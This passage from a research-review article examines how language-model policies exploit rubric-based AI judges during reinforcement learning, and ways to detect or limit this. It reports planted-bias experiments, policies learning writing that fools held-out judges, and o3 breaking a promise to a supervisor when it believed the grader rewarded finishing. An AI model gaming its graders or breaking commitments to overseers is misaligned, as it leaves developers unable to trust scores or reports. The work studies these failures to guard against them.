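Three frontier models are expensive to run at every check, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no outside judge. They call it the self-internalization gap, and it works like this:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's own prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions.
2. Calculate how probable the policy finds each answer, first with the rubric in the prompt and then without it. Probabilities are on a logarithmic scale and averaged over the tokens, or word fragments, in the answer.
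3. Subtract the figure with the rubric from the figure without it, and average the differences.

The result is normally negative because the policy was given the rubric when it wrote the answers. The closer the result gets to zero, the more the policy's writing without the rubric resembles its writing with it.

With the weak judges, the gap narrowed until the middle of training and then levelled off or widened again, while with the strong judges it kept narrowing to the end. Within each run, the gap closely followed the reference judges' scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of them. A developer who stopped the medical runs with the weak judge at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% in the reference score, compared with up to 1.81% by waiting for the training score to peak.

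This is an easy way to check whether the policy is learning to satisfy the judge instead of the rubric. It can't detect a bad rubric, because a policy that learns a bad rubric perfectly will also close the gap. That seems to have happened in the medical run with the strong judge, where the gap kept narrowing although judges without the rubric came to prefer the original model.

### Planting a bias to see whether the policy finds it

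Researchers can't easily tell from an ordinary run which of a judge's biases the policy exploited, or when the exploitation started. Wang and colleagues therefore built CHERRL, an environment in which they planted the bias themselves. One judge scored each answer on its rubric. A second judge checked for one irrelevant feature, and answers that had it received a bonus of 0.5, which was large given that a rubric score above 0.5 counted as a success. The policy, Qwen3-4B, received only the combined score, but the researchers could track the two parts separately.

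The researchers tested four features on two training tasks. They used odds ratios to measure how strongly each feature was associated with success on the task over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
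| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| | Three-part structure | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| | Praise for its own answer | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| | Blessings and kind wishes | Not reported | Not observed |
| Medical conversations | Blessings and kind wishes | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| | Praise for its own answer | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| | Three-part structure | Not reported | Not observed |

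Within each task, the policy first exploited the feature that already tended to accompany good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the task makes such a feature more common, so the policy receives the bonus more often. This would make the earliest exploitation hard to notice, because the answers that show it are often good. The evidence is limited because each task had only three exploited features, and self-praise came last on both tasks, perhaps for some other reason. Wang and colleagues did find the same pattern with smaller and larger bonuses.

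How quickly a feature spread also depended on how easily the policy could produce it. When prompted to, Qwen3-4B used the particular words every time and praised itself 95% of the time, but produced the three-part structure only 66% of the time. That structure spread more slowly than any other exploited feature.

Wang and colleagues think that in the two runs without exploitation, the feature was too rare for the policy to find in the time available. If so, a serious bias in a judge can be harmless in one run and still ruin a longer one.

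The planted biases also made training less effective at improving medical ability. Training on medical conversations without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Adding a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1, while bonuses for particular words and for blessings raised it only to 44.4 and 43.2. These figures come from one small model and artificially consistent biases, and natural biases may be harder to learn.

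Because Wang and colleagues knew when exploitation started in each run, they could also test ways of detecting it. An AI agent searched the training logs, which contained the prompts, rubrics, answers and combined scores but no sign of the planted bias. It dated the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which read the policy's reasoning at 16 fixed points, missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. The comparison covered only runs in which exploitation occurred, so it does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

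### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

Even when a model is trained with a strong judge, its answers can improve according to the rubrics but get worse according to judges who don't see them. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge to those of the original model on 500 prompts. The three reference judge models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they were not.

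They also rated the answers from 1 to 7, again without the rubrics.

| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual accuracy | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The policy got better at completeness and worse at everything else, though the overall decline was smaller with the strong judge than with the weak one. After training with the strong judge, GPT-5.4's overall rating of the policy fell by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 with the weak judge.

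The rubrics help explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and nearly half of the total weight was for stating particular facts. Only 8.6% of the weight penalised faults, including 3.6% for checking whether the answer was correct. A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer about a child's fever, but can't list every false or irrelevant thing the answer might add.

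The policy followed those incentives. Its share of the points for including things rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its share of the points for avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 26% of the points to 60%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Points for extra material offset the faults that came with it, as they did in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

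Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. Answers that included more of the listed items also contained more errors, mainly because they made more claims. The proportion of claims that were wrong barely changed, but a reader of the longer answers will still encounter more false ones.

The judges' instructions affect how much the 78.4% should count. "Rubric-free" here means that the judges rated answers without the criteria used in training. They had no rubric for the particular question, but Mahmoud and colleagues told them to rate the five qualities before giving an overall rating, to pay special attention to accuracy, and to count false claims. An answer with five or more false claims was to get the lowest mark for accuracy, however long it was, and a long list with several errors was to score below a shorter answer that was fully accurate.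 These instructions limited the judges' freedom to decide what mattered and made an answer almost three times as long likely to lose.

Results on HealthBench, whose rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults, were less one-sided. Judges without a rubric preferred the original model in 57% of the cases where both panels reached a majority verdict. The overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41, while the HealthBench score rose. No person compared the full answers in either test, so it is uncertain how patients or doctors would have ranked them.

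The results also call for caution because Mahmoud and colleagues ran each version only once, with policies far smaller than the best models of 2026, and the reference judges may share some of the training judges' blind spots. However, they found that the judges agreed with medical and science experts on individual criteria about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

Their evidence that the rubrics' imbalance caused the decline is also only correlational, because they did not train a policy on more balanced rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides part of that missing experiment. Regrouping its medical criteria or adding one broad criterion repaired some of the damage.

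### Telling a judge's error from a gap in the criteria

The training score rises with both of these problems, but the checks that Mahmoud and colleagues used can distinguish them.

| What the checks find | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The training judge credits a criterion, and better judges reading the same words do not | The judge applied it badly |
| Careful judges credit a criterion although that part of the answer is wrong | The criterion is too vague |
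| Careful judges score every criterion correctly, but prefer the lower-scoring answer as a whole | The rubric leaves something out |

The middle case is easy to misclassify. In an example from *RubricArmor*, a rubric asked for a definition of convergence without making clear what convergence means, and a wrong definition got full marks. A strict judge might have rejected that answer while a lenient one accepted it, and Mahmoud and colleagues' method would then count that as the lenient judge's error. Some of the errors they counted are probably faults in the rubrics' wording.

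The longer the strong-judge policy trained on the incomplete rubric, the more it neglected what the rubric left out. Only judges who were not using the rubric could reveal these omissions. If the developer had evaluated the policy with the same rubric, even with better judges, the training would have looked like a success.

These experiments do not show that the developer should have trained the policy with a rubric-free judge, because none of them included such training. In Gunjal and colleagues' study, a policy trained that way did worse on HealthBench than one trained with rubrics. A judge without a rubric has biases too, and training would select for answers that exploit them. The rubric-free judges were useful to Mahmoud and colleagues because the policy had never been trained on the judges' verdicts.

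### Models that work out what the grader wants

In the cases described so far, a policy could exploit its judge without knowing that a judge existed. It only had to produce a rewarded feature by chance and then produce it more often. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, studies what it calls reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

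A model can hack its reward without thinking about who scores it. It may, for example, learn to skip difficult software tests as a habit. A reward-seeking model, meanwhile, may behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour, which makes it hard to distinguish from a model that simply does what its developers want.

To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed:

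1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one thing and another party, such as the company's leadership, wants the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on those documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same task and measured how differently they behaved.

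They did not put the grader's preference in the prompt because models often recognise such prompts as tests. They included a second party because a model told only what the grader likes might assume users like it too.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's o3 at several stages of one training run, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then complete the work only by using it.

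| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the fuller account, reports that the late model already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had read any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It became honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described leaders who wanted the task finished at any cost.

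The model changed in a similar way on harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more, while their behaviour in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another organisation had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tasks. On one style choice, it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

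This is good evidence that the o3 run made the model more sensitive to its beliefs about graders. But the evidence comes from one run, tested mostly on short programming tasks, and the method depends on the model absorbing invented facts. The documents also described automatic code graders rather than rubrics, and nobody compared fixed criteria with changing ones.

Even so, it makes the CHERRL results less reassuring in one respect. A policy that learns only by trial and error may never discover that the grader is biased toward something the policy rarely does, but a model that can reason about its grader might guess what the grader rewards and try it on purpose.

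Knowing the criteria greatly raises a model's score. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the medical rubrics in the untrained policy's prompt, it earned 75% of the available points from the reference judges, compared with 25% without the rubrics. In the run with the weak judge, the policy never scored above 38% during training when it answered without seeing the rubric.

This creates a difficulty for preregistration that scientists do not have. Publishing a research plan is harmless because it doesn't change the data. But a published rubric, or an article describing what a company's graders reward, could end up in a later model's training text and affect its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues changed their models' behaviour with documents of this kind, though no experiment has tested whether publishing a real rubric has the same effect. A developer can avoid the risk by publishing only the rubric's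 digital fingerprint before training, which proves that the criteria existed without revealing them, and releasing the text afterwards.

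## Keeping a measure that the model is not trained on

Mahmoud and colleagues could see their medical policy getting worse only because they had judges whose scores were not used to train it. A developer who wants the same warning has to keep at least one measure out of training. This is hard because the developer can rerun an AI judge until it gives the verdict they want, and a second judge may make the same mistakes as the training judge.

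### Committing before the model exists

Preregistration works best when the data do not exist yet. A psychologist who registers an analysis before recruiting anyone can't have already tried ten versions on the data. But anyone can run a released language model hundreds of times on the same texts. A researcher who uses one to label data can reword the prompt until the labels support the hypothesis, then register that prompt and run it again as the official analysis.

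Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose making the researcher wait for a model that nobody can use yet:

1. The researcher works out the prompt, settings and analysis on existing models.
2. The researcher registers all of these, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. When the first eligible model comes out, the researcher runs the registered analysis on it and reports the result.

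An outsider should be able to apply the eligibility rule to any new release. Otherwise the researcher could dismiss an inconvenient model as unsuitable. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming the model families and setting limits on price, benchmark scores and the share of unusable outputs.

They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the correct share of AI reviews is zero, and a manipulation succeeded if the models labelled 3% or more as AI-written. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and had to pick the day with fewer calories. The second day was lower in about half the pairs. For a researcher hoping to show that a diet had worked, a manipulation succeeded if the models picked the second day in 53% or more of the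 pairs.

The simulated researcher had 11 configurations to choose from, including leading instructions, worked examples, batches of ten items and more random sampling. Thomas and colleagues ran them on 20 models from four companies. Whenever a configuration succeeded on one model, they checked whether it also succeeded on the next model released.

| Task | Successful manipulations | Failed on the next model | Share blocked (95% confidence interval) |
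|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% (53.5–87.5%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% (58.2–83.7%) |

Most of these results came from models that already existed, but Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on March 25, 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven manipulations that had succeeded on the model before it failed on Grok 4.20.

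The protection held up fairly well against a cleverer researcher. It blocked at least 60% of manipulations when the researcher registered whichever configuration had the strongest effect on the latest model, or had succeeded most often so far. It blocked at least half when the researcher used only one company's models, though some of those figures rest on very few cases. The next model could also detect real effects. When Thomas and colleagues planted a true difference in the food diaries, the next model detected it about as often as the original model did on a fresh sample. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

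### Why most of the manipulations failed

The share blocked depends on how easily a configuration can cross the threshold by luck. By a count from the published results, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%) crossed the threshold on the food diaries. Configurations that had just succeeded crossed it again on the next model 27% of the time. Success on one model therefore barely predicted success on the next, and many of the "manipulations" were probably luck. Someone labelling the 100 pairs by tossing a coin would reach 53% about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues deliberately chose a low threshold to detect small shifts, and they note that a conventional significance test would require 59%.

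The peer reviews give better evidence that some manipulations carry over from one model to the next. In the reviews, 26% of the combinations that had succeeded on the previous model crossed the threshold, compared with 12% of all combinations.

The protocol probably works mainly by allowing the researcher only one attempt. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be manipulated by at least one of the 11 configurations, so a researcher who waited for a newer model without committing to anything could have searched again. The protocol also can't stop someone from privately registering several plans, unless the registry limits duplicates or eventually makes every entry public.

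### From tuning prompts to training a policy

A developer can use the same protocol for a final evaluation. Before training ends, the developer locks the test questions, the criteria, the judge's prompt and the eligibility rule. The first eligible judge released after training grades the finished policy. The policy can't have trained on this judge's scores, and the team can't have adjusted the prompt to suit that judge. Waiting a few weeks is tolerable before a major release. The protocol can't supply the scores used in training, which have to come from a judge that already exists.

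The figure of roughly 73% does not carry over to AI training. Thomas and colleagues considered a researcher trying 11 configurations, while a policy in a loop like Gunjal and colleagues' writes hundreds of thousands of answers and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The researcher's tricks also depended on how a particular model responded to its instructions and settings. A policy can raise its score through features of the answers themselves, such as extra length or a confident tone, and the new judge will be scoring those same answers. If it overrates the same features as the old judge, they will raise its scores too.

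A new judge also becomes less useful each time the team acts on its scores. If the team retrains after a bad result and uses the same judge again, it starts selecting for that judge's errors, much as it would by picking the checkpoint that the judge scored highest out of ten.

### How much a second judge can reveal

In the earlier simplified case, the best of 16 answers scored about 2.5 on average, of which 1.25 was quality and 1.25 was the judge's error. Suppose a second judge, just as accurate, marks that same answer, and let ρ be the correlation between the two judges' errors. The expected mark from the second judge is then

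1.25 + 1.25ρ

| Correlation between the judges' errors | Training judge's mark | Second judge's mark | Share of the inflation revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.25 | All |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.88 | Half |
| 0.9 | 2.50 | 2.38 | A tenth |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | None |

The developer sees only the two judges' scores. If the scores are close, the policy may be as good as its score, or both judges may be wrong in the same way. A developer choosing a second judge therefore needs to know how its mistakes relate to the training judge's, which its overall accuracy doesn't show.

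Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured this overlap for five judges with very different designs. Two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation. The other three are inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five applied the same criteria to texts that people had already judged, including chemistry answers, learners' essays and chatbot replies, for a total of 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion.

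Judges that work this differently can still make the same errors. In the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, Rao and Callison-Burch found that 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated the error, compared with the 50.3% they would expect if errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

On criteria with several levels, the judges also agreed with one another more than with people. When they rated chatbot replies from the HelpSteer2 benchmark, agreement between judges in Jev's group averaged 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while their agreement with the human ratings averaged 0.31.

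When several judges confidently reject a human label, the label itself may be wrong, so some of these shared errors may not be errors. Jev and the language models also gave lower ratings than people did on six of the seven sets of graded material, which could happen if the human raters followed unwritten conventions. Either way, adding more AI judges won't show where people would disagree with all of them, which is a problem for a developer who wants to know what users will think of an answer.

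Combining judges helped little. Rao and Callison-Burch calculated that if a decision model passed its uncertain cases to a language model, the combination would beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with ideal cutoffs. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated the errors. Rao and Callison-Burch cite earlier research on more than 350 models, which found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. Choosing a second judge from another company is still sensible, but it doesn't make the judges' errors independent.

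### When the held-out judge is fooled too

None of the answers in that comparison came from a policy trained to score well with a judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show what can happen when a policy is trained this way.

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, a capable open model, as the "gold-standard" judge. They trained smaller judges on its scores, then used those judges to score the policies during training. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The gold-standard judge scored the policies on 1,000 new prompts but was not used directly to train them.

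Policies trained with the judges that didn't reason showed the familiar pattern, in which their training scores kept rising while their scores from the gold-standard judge began to fall. Giving those judges rubrics written by the gold-standard judge did not solve the problem. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored very well with the gold-standard judge, so a developer who relied on that check would have concluded that the training had succeeded.

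When the researchers then read the answers, they found that the policies had learned a standard way of writing that got high scores from judges without doing what the user had asked. It worked on the gold-standard judge even though that judge's instructions included a rule against answers designed to win high scores.

It also worked on a judge that was not part of the experiment. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On creative writing, a trained policy with only 8 billion parameters beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time and ranked above much stronger models.

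The trick worked on the gold-standard judge partly because that judge was not very independent of the reasoning judges used in training. Those judges had been trained on its written reasoning as well as its marks, and Liu and colleagues found that without this reasoning they did not produce policies that scored well with it. The more closely a training judge imitates the judge used for checking, the more of the training judge's errors the check will miss. This can't explain why the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, so the trick must have exploited a weakness that the models shared.

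Testing the judges on a fixed set of answers would have given little warning. After their training, the two kinds of judge differed much less in their agreement with the gold-standard judge on such a set, yet they produced very different policies. A fixed set shows how often a judge is wrong on ordinary text, but training pushes a policy toward the text that the judge gets wrong.

The judges in this experiment are weaker than the best models of late 2026, and the same trick may not work on newer ones. But the policy was even weaker than the judges, and it learned the trick without anyone's help. The easiest protection is for people to read a sample of answers, including some of the highest-scoring ones, before anyone trusts a score. A small model suddenly outranking much larger ones is also a reason to check its answers.

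### Dropping part of the rubric at each step

Another approach is to make the training score itself harder to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues leave a different random part of each rubric out of the reward at every training step, always keeping at least three criteria. The reward uses the same remaining criteria for all 16 answers to a prompt, because otherwise an answer could score higher just by getting easier criteria. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one request, so the method needs no extra judging.

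The table gives average scores from the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on test questions from outside the training data. The averages cover steps 400 to 600, late in training. The last column gives the best score that the policy trained without dropout reached at any point.

| Subject and policy size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped | Best score without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
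| Medicine, 8 billion parameters | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

Dropout helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons and hurt in none, with gains of up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. For the largest science policy, it also cut the average gap between the two judges' scores from 37 points to about 30. Dropout hardly changed the scores on the training rubrics, so the policies were still learning the task.

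The last column matters more, though. In every row, stopping at the right moment without dropout would have produced a better policy than using dropout and training to the end. Dropout slowed the decline but barely changed the peak. To find the peak, a developer needs a measure that isn't used in training, such as the stronger judge's scores. That judge costs about 20 times as much as the training judge, but it only has to score a test set every 20 steps. The best of 30 checkpoints will look slightly better than it is, but not by enough to explain a 10-point gap in science.

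Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together, a version called Block Dropout. If three criteria in a rubric test for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, there is only a one in eight chance that all three are dropped, so a trick that satisfies them usually still earns reward. Dropping them as a group raises that chance to one in two. Block Dropout improved the stronger judge's scores further at the same dropout rate.

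Dropout eventually returns every criterion to the reward, so a developer who wants a held-out measure could set some criteria aside permanently. If the score on the training criteria rises while the score on the reserved ones stalls, the policy is probably learning the rubric better than the task. But the policy receives no direct training on the reserved criteria, so they shouldn't include anything as important as the emergency advice for a feverish child.

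### Could more variety encourage reward-seeking?

Making the reward less predictable might have an unwelcome side effect. A policy that can't rely on any particular shortcut may do better by learning a general strategy for working out what the grader will reward.

*Rubric Dropout* measures the damage from shortcuts but doesn't explain which habits spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, a trait's average level changes in proportion to the covariance between the trait and success. In the paper's simulation, a trait tended to accompany good answers but had no effect on the reward, and its level closely followed the equation's predictions. A trait can therefore spread even if no criterion mentions it, but only if it appears in some answers.

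Suppose a policy trains on ten kinds of task. A strategy that works on all ten can be reinforced at every step, while a trick that works on only one can be reinforced in just a tenth of the training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors, offers a mathematical framework for this kind of selection. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward itself.

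*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a simpler mathematical model. In that model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough. The variety needed follows roughly a power law in the starting rarity.

Evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew during one training run of OpenAI's o3, but they did not vary how diverse the training was. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to repeat their experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow, or o3 may have been unusual, and one negative result on a different model is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

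This prediction should not count heavily against dropout, because dropout adds much less variety than new tasks and new graders would. It changes which criteria apply, but the prompts, the judge and the full list of criteria stay the same. Yang and colleagues also show mathematically that, before the algorithm standardises the scores, dropout leaves the average push towards each criterion unchanged, apart from a common scaling factor. It adds noise, mostly for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion.

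The risk is still worth testing, because a policy that learned to please the judge in general would score well whichever criteria remained. A developer could train one policy with dropout and one without, then use Højmark and colleagues' method to see which responds more to beliefs about its grader. The smaller gap between judges in Yang and colleagues' experiments is mildly reassuring, but their largest policy had only 8 billion parameters and may have been too weak to reason usefully about a grader. Even a clear increase in reward-seeking might not show up in the gap if the stronger judge shared the weaknesses the policy had learned to exploit.

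### Publishing the criteria or withholding them

Preregistration depends on a public plan, since readers can't compare an article with a plan they never see. But economists who study incentives have found good reasons for secrecy. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models an employee with two tasks who knows which one is easier for him. The employer wants both done but doesn't know which is easier. If the employer announces how much each task pays, the employee can concentrate on the easy one. If the employee doesn't know which task will pay more, he has a reason to divide his effort so that he earns something either way.

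The drawback of this protection is that the employee bears more risk. According to Ederer and colleagues, secrecy is more likely to be worthwhile when the employer badly needs both tasks done, when the employee only weakly prefers one task to the other, when the employee is strongly averse to risk, and when the employer can measure performance precisely.

The result depends on risk aversion, which makes it hard to apply to a policy. Suppose a reward measures only completeness half the time and only accuracy the other half. An answer that is entirely complete and not at all accurate scores 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5. A balanced answer scores 0.5 every time. A cautious employee would prefer the balanced answer, but standard training aims to raise the average reward, which is the same for both. If completeness is easier to learn, the policy will probably specialise in it. The mechanism in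 this model is therefore probably not what makes dropout work. Yang and colleagues suggest that noise discourages reliance on any one criterion, but they offer this only as an intuition.

The model fits the developer's team much better. The people training a policy know which improvements are easy, and they may badly want to avoid failing a release test. If they know the test's exact questions and weights, they can work on those and neglect the rest, but if they know only that it covers accuracy, safety and usefulness, they have a reason to work on all three.

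The policy learns what the training rubric rewards from the scores it receives, so hiding the rubric from the public does little to hide it from the policy. The value of a held-out test depends on the policy never receiving scores from it or training on its text, and on the team not using its results to choose between training runs.

Outside reviewers can see everything without weakening either measure, as long as they keep it confidential.

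| | Outside reviewers | Training team | Policy | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training rubric | Full text before training | Full text | Learns from its scores | Fingerprint before training, text afterwards |
| Held-out test | Full text before training | General subjects only | No scores and no text | Fingerprint before training, text once the test is retired |

Readers who have only the fingerprint can't judge whether the criteria are any good. Until the criteria are published, they have to rely on the reviewers, which is one more reason for the reviewers to be independent of the developer. Publishing the held-out test also has a drawback, because the next model may be trained on it. The developer then needs a new test, and readers can't be sure that scores on the old and new tests are comparable. The developer could instead publish part of the test after each release and keep the rest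 for the next model, so that both models are tested on some of the same unpublished questions.

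## Changing the criteria during training without bending them to the results

When a held-out measure shows that a policy is getting worse at something its rubric leaves out, the developer still has to decide whether to change the rubric. Keeping it lets the policy go on exploiting the gap, as Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy did. But if the developer rewrites it after reading the answers, the new criteria may favor whichever answers or training method the developer already prefers.

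Scientists face the same conflict when a registered plan turns out to be flawed. They can depart from the plan and justify the change, or decide in advance when and how the plan may change.

### Departures that make a test stronger

In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), Lakens argues that a deviation can make a test more or less severe, meaning more or less likely to expose a false claim. He covers deviations prompted by unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing information, violated assumptions and failed auxiliary hypotheses. An auxiliary hypothesis is a background belief the test relies on, for example that a questionnaire measures what it is supposed to.

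Suppose the blood pressure monitors at one hospital in a drug trial were faulty. Dropping that hospital improves the test if the team learned of the fault from calibration records. But if the team checked the monitors only at hospitals where the drug did badly, dropping the hospital makes a useless drug more likely to pass.

Mayo, the philosopher behind the idea of severity, also argues in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026) that researchers can sometimes use the same data to form a hypothesis and to test it severely. In her example, she tried to identify the type of car that had dented hers by looking for a tail fin that matched the dent. She used the dent both to form her hypothesis and to test it, but the test was still severe because the wrong type of fin would almost never have fitted. She accepts trials that adapt to incoming data, provided they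 also test their hypotheses severely.

Some rubric revisions are easy to justify without knowing which model they favour. If an answer claims that antibiotics cure every fever, a physician can confirm the claim is false without knowing which model wrote it. A new criterion that rewards "a reassuring tone" is more suspect, since the developer may have thought of it only because the favoured model sounds reassuring.

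Rubin (2025) discusses a harder case, in which a researcher plans to fit a straight line but then switches to logarithms. Mayo and the statistician David Cox hold that she needs no correction if she switched because the logarithms fit the data better, but does need one if she tried both and kept the more significant result. Rubin asks what happens when the new analysis both fits better and is more significant, since readers would then need to know her motive to decide whether a correction is needed. He argues that a deviation prompted by the sample raises the false positive rate by an unknown amount, even if it improves the analysis. A developer is in the same position when repairing a real gap in a rubric also puts a favoured method ahead.

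*Best Laid Plans* (Willroth and Atherton, 2024) advises psychologists that a deviation from a registered plan is probably justified if the study can't proceed without it or if it clearly improves the research. Otherwise, researchers should follow the plan and present the alternative as an extra analysis. They may update the registered plan until they know the results. After that, they should leave the plan unchanged and report any deviation in the article.

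Researchers seem to lose little by disclosing deviations. Willroth and Atherton surveyed 34 psychology editors about how deviations affect their view of a manuscript. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), the editors rated the effect of a disclosed deviation at 3.3 and that of a deviation reviewers had to discover at 1.3. Only a fifth of the invited editors are in the sample, and they may care more about openness than most editors do.

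### Planning the change in advance

Clinical trials avoid many arguments about motive by planning changes before the trial starts. Suppose a trial will enrol 400 patients, but the team wants to stop early if the drug clearly works. The team plans to analyse the results after 200 patients and again after 400. If it uses the usual 5% threshold both times, a useless drug has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing above 5%. Statisticians can calculate stricter thresholds that keep the overall chance at 5%.

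| Plan | Threshold at 200 patients | Threshold at 400 patients | Chance that a useless drug passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the end | None | 5% | 5% |
| Two tests, unadjusted | 5% | 5% | 8.3% |
| Two tests, equally strict | 2.9% | 2.9% | 5% |
| Two tests, very strict at first | 0.5% | 4.8% | 5% |

Simmons and colleagues' simulated researchers who added participants after a failed test also took a second look at the data, but without a stricter threshold. A trial team that plans a second look has to use stricter thresholds. Under the last plan in the table, this makes little difference if the trial runs to the end, since the threshold there is 4.8%, close to the usual one.

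Some planned changes need no correction because they don't depend on the results. Willroth and Atherton preregistered that their survey would stay open for a week. If fewer than 100 editors replied, they would send a reminder and wait three more days, which is what happened. The number of replies doesn't show what the editors think, so the extension couldn't favour a particular answer.

Nobody can calculate a false positive rate for rubric revisions, because there is no agreed model of how often a bad revision would look good. A developer can still decide in advance what will trigger a revision, and choose something other than the training score.

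### People discover their criteria by grading

More careful planning would not remove the need to revise criteria. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) reports that people need criteria to grade a model's outputs, but work out some of those criteria by grading. In the study, nine practitioners used a tool for writing automatic checks. They added criteria when they met new kinds of bad output and reinterpreted criteria they already had, which the paper calls criteria drift.

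The study was small and qualitative, and it shows that people's criteria changed, not that the later ones were better. Grading sample answers before training would let people do some of this learning early, but it can't reveal faults that appear only after the policy has adapted to the rubric.

Later experiments have tested whether revising criteria during training produces a better policy. In the three described below, language models make the revisions, so the experiments don't show whether revisions by people would help.

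### Adding criteria at every step

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, start from faults that a rubric writer would struggle to foresee. One chemistry rubric gives nine points for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about acids gets the same full marks as one that doesn't. Their method, OnlineRubrics, revises the rubric as follows:

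1. At each training step, the current policy answers a prompt eight times. A comparison model, which is either the original model or the policy from the previous step, does the same.
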